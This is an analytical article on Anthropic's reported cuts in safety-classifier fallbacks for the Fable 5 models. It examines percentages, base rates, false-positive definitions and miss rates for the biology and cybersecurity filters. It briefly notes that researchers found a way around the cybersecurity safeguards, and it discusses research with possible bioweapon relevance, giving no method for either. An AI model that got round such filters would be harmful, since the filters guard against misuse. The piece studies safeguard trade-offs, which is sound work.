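As with the older classifiers, a broad average can hide heavy blocking in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports scores from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when Vals counted them as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting blocked questions as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the filter must have blocked more than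 a third of the questions.

### One category and the total

The 85% cut applies only to biology. According to a footnote to the August announcement, total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (an assistant for office work), 17% on Claude Code (a programming tool) and 7% on the developer platform. If nothing else changed, dividing each of these figures by 85% gives biology's share of that product's fallbacks before the update.

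| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

The last column assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product, but the 85% may be an average. Even so, biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%, so biology's share of fallbacks must have been at least as large as the percentage fall in all fallbacks, which was 67% on Claude.ai. On the developer platform, if the 8% is right, even a perfect biology filter would have removed only about one fallback in 12.

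For every 100 fallbacks on Claude.ai before the update, about 12 biology fallbacks and 21 others remain. A second 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower this new total by only about 30%, because most of the remaining fallbacks have other causes.

### How many sessions have a fallback

Converting these percentages into a number of fallbacks requires the starting rate on each product. The closest published figure is from the launch, when Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As an illustration, if the rate were exactly 5% on every product and fell by the percentages in the footnote, it would drop to about 1.7% on Claude.ai, 2.3% on Cowork, 4.2% on Claude Code and 4.7% on the developer platform. For every 10,000 sessions on each product, the update would prevent fallbacks in 335 on Claude.ai and 35 on the developer platform.

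The real numbers could be quite different. The 5% figure is an upper limit and an average, so one product's rate could be 1% and another's 10%. It also counts sessions with at least one fallback, while the footnote's percentages describe fallbacks. A long programming session could have several. Anthropic published the 5% figure on launch day, so it probably comes mostly from people who had early access.

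The starting rate had also changed by August. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. It restored the model on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so fallbacks on Claude Code were probably more common just before the biology update than at launch, by an unknown amount.

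The drop in fallbacks also depends on how many biology questions people ask. Anthropic measured the 85% in its own testing, and some users may have stopped asking Fable 5 about biology after seeing it switch models. If they returned because of the better filter and the number of biology questions doubled, biology fallbacks would fall by only 70%.

The starting rate is much clearer for biology questions alone. Anthropic says the filter blocked almost all of them at launch, so an 85% cut would leave about one in seven blocked. When a rate starts near 100%, the relative and absolute reductions are almost the same, so the percentage can't overstate the gain by much. The absolute gain would be smaller in subjects where the launch filter was less strict. For the college medicine questions in the outside test, an 85% cut would lower the rate from 53% to 8%, a drop of 45 percentage points.

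### Which blocks the 85% counts

Anthropic has described the 85% cut in two ways. In August, it said "biology-related fallbacks" had fallen by 85%, which would include requests that Anthropic still means to block. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be exactly right only if almost all of the original blocks were of these benign requests.

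If the August description is correct and the new filter still stops every harmful or dual-use request (one that could serve a good or a bad purpose), blocks of harmless requests must have fallen by more than 85%. The table shows how much more, depending on what share of the original blocks Anthropic wants to keep.

| Share of launch blocks that were harmful or dual-use | Fall in harmless blocks | Share of remaining blocks that are harmful or dual-use |
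|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 7% |
| 5% | 89% | 33% |
| 10% | 94% | 67% |

The share can't be above 15%, because only 15% of the blocks remain. The last column is the filter's positive predictive value, which varies far more than the fall in harmless blocks. If the September description is correct and 10% of the launch blocks were harmful or dual-use, total biology fallbacks fell by at most about 77%.

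Some coverage left out this distinction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions for medical or biology questions, without limiting this to elementary ones. A virologist who read that might expect a large improvement and see none. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) did mention that the filter still blocked virology and toxicology.

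### Fewer false positives by changing the rule

Anthropic's classifier learns from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow. For the August update, the company rewrote those rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for feedback, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier is now better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it also allows content the company used to block deliberately.

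That content was in what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its filters to block some requests that are very likely harmless so that they also catch harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than usual. Fable 5 launched with an especially wide margin. Narrowing it lowers false positives even if the classifier is no more accurate, much as raising the threshold does. The 85% figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from a narrower margin and how much from a more accurate classifier.

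The cybersecurity filter in Fable 5.1, released on September 1, is a clearer case. Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because it now allows people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The earlier filter blocked such requests on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so when Anthropic changes what it intends to block, some blocks that used to be correct become false positives.

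Suppose the old filter blocks 100 requests: 20 to build attack tools, 40 to look for vulnerabilities, and 40 ordinary coding requests flagged by mistake. The new filter blocks the same 20 attack requests, allows the vulnerability searches, and blocks only 20 ordinary coding requests by mistake.

| What is counted | Old filter | New filter | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives under the old rule | 40 | 20 | 50% |
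| All blocks | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| False positives under the new rule | 80 | 20 | 75% |

All three percentages describe the same update. The 50% best measures the reduction in the classifier's mistakes, and the 60% best measures the reduction in interruptions for users. The 75% is the most flattering because calculating it means counting the 40 vulnerability searches as errors, even though the filter was following its instructions. Anthropic's announcement uses 60% for both false positives and interventions per session. The two reductions would be the same only if nearly all the original interventions, and nearly all those removed, were false positives.

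The baseline is also ambiguous. Anthropic compares the new filter with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the stricter July version. If that version had raised interventions 50% above the launch level, a 60% cut from the July level would be only a 40% cut from the launch level. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter is still more likely to trigger than the one on Claude Opus 5.

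### Harmful requests that get through

A filter with looser rules may also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. In June, by contrast, Anthropic published how often its cybersecurity classifier caught the reported technique, but not how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged.

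"Generally" could cover a wide range of detection rates. If the old classifier caught 99.9% of harmful requests and the new one catches 99%, both generally trigger, but the new one misses ten times as many. For a filter meant to prevent a biological attack, that tenfold increase is more informative than the absolute change of 0.9 percentage points, which looks trivial beside an 85% cut in fallbacks. How much the increase matters also depends on how many people attempt such requests.

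At least a few people seem to make worrying requests. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Five known cases are far too few to estimate a base rate, and the research may have had a legitimate purpose.

A missed request doesn't lead directly to a weapon, either. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterward. When it tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them with a catastrophic scenario. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. The company judges the remaining catastrophic risk from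 chemical and biological weapons to be low but not negligible. A small rise in missed requests would therefore be less alarming, though none of this shows whether misses rose.

### Health questions and professional research

Students, people with everyday health questions, and doctors who use Fable 5 for clinical tasks gained the most from the update, but many of them had lost little from the blocking. For the combined score on GPQA Diamond to reach 93%, the weaker model, Opus, must have answered at least about 85% of the blocked questions correctly. A student whose homework question goes to Opus will often get an equally good answer.

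A fallback can still be a nuisance. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the chat stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original question may then trigger the filter again. The filter also checks files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it. Unless the developer has set up a fallback, a blocked request on the developer platform fails, as it did with the earlier classifiers.

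Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology filter blocks before the model has produced any output, but not for cybersecurity blocks at the same stage. The company says it charges in the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, including biology, and that charging discourages coordinated attacks on the filters. It doesn't give the rates. A low rate could mean that few biology blocks are wrong or just that the filter rarely fires across all traffic, and a customer who pays for wrong blocks would want to know which.

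The filter still blocks professional biologists, who probably lose the most from it. Anthropic reports that its own protein experts did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. But Fable 5 sends most work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. Much of this work is harmless. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

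When the filter blocks a vaccine researcher, Anthropic doesn't count the block as a false positive, because the filter is supposed to stop dual-use requests. The block is still a false positive by the ordinary definition. Anthropic could therefore bring its own count close to zero while still blocking nearly every professional biologist.

### Later versions and vetted access

Fable 5.1 kept the August biology safeguards and mainly changed the cybersecurity ones. This probably mattered more to programmers than the biology update, even though the percentage cut was smaller (60% rather than 85%). Of every 100 fallbacks on Claude Code before August, the biology update removed about 17. If cybersecurity safeguards caused all 80 of the fallbacks unrelated to biology, a 60% cut would remove 48. Some of the 80 had other causes, such as suspected copying of the model, but the cybersecurity update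 would still remove more fallbacks than the biology update if cybersecurity caused at least 29 of the original 100.

The burden on developers was enough to affect business. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic vets biologists who want to ask dual-use questions instead of allowing everyone to ask them. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers a Mythos model with looser biology safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, the first participants had already enrolled, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organizations. Life scientists can now apply for access to the newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

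Vetting lowers the base rate of harmful requests among people who get access, so the same request is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from one of them. This justifies a looser filter for that group, even if the classifier is no more accurate. A researcher who gets access could see blocks fall by far more than 85%, while one still waiting would see no change.
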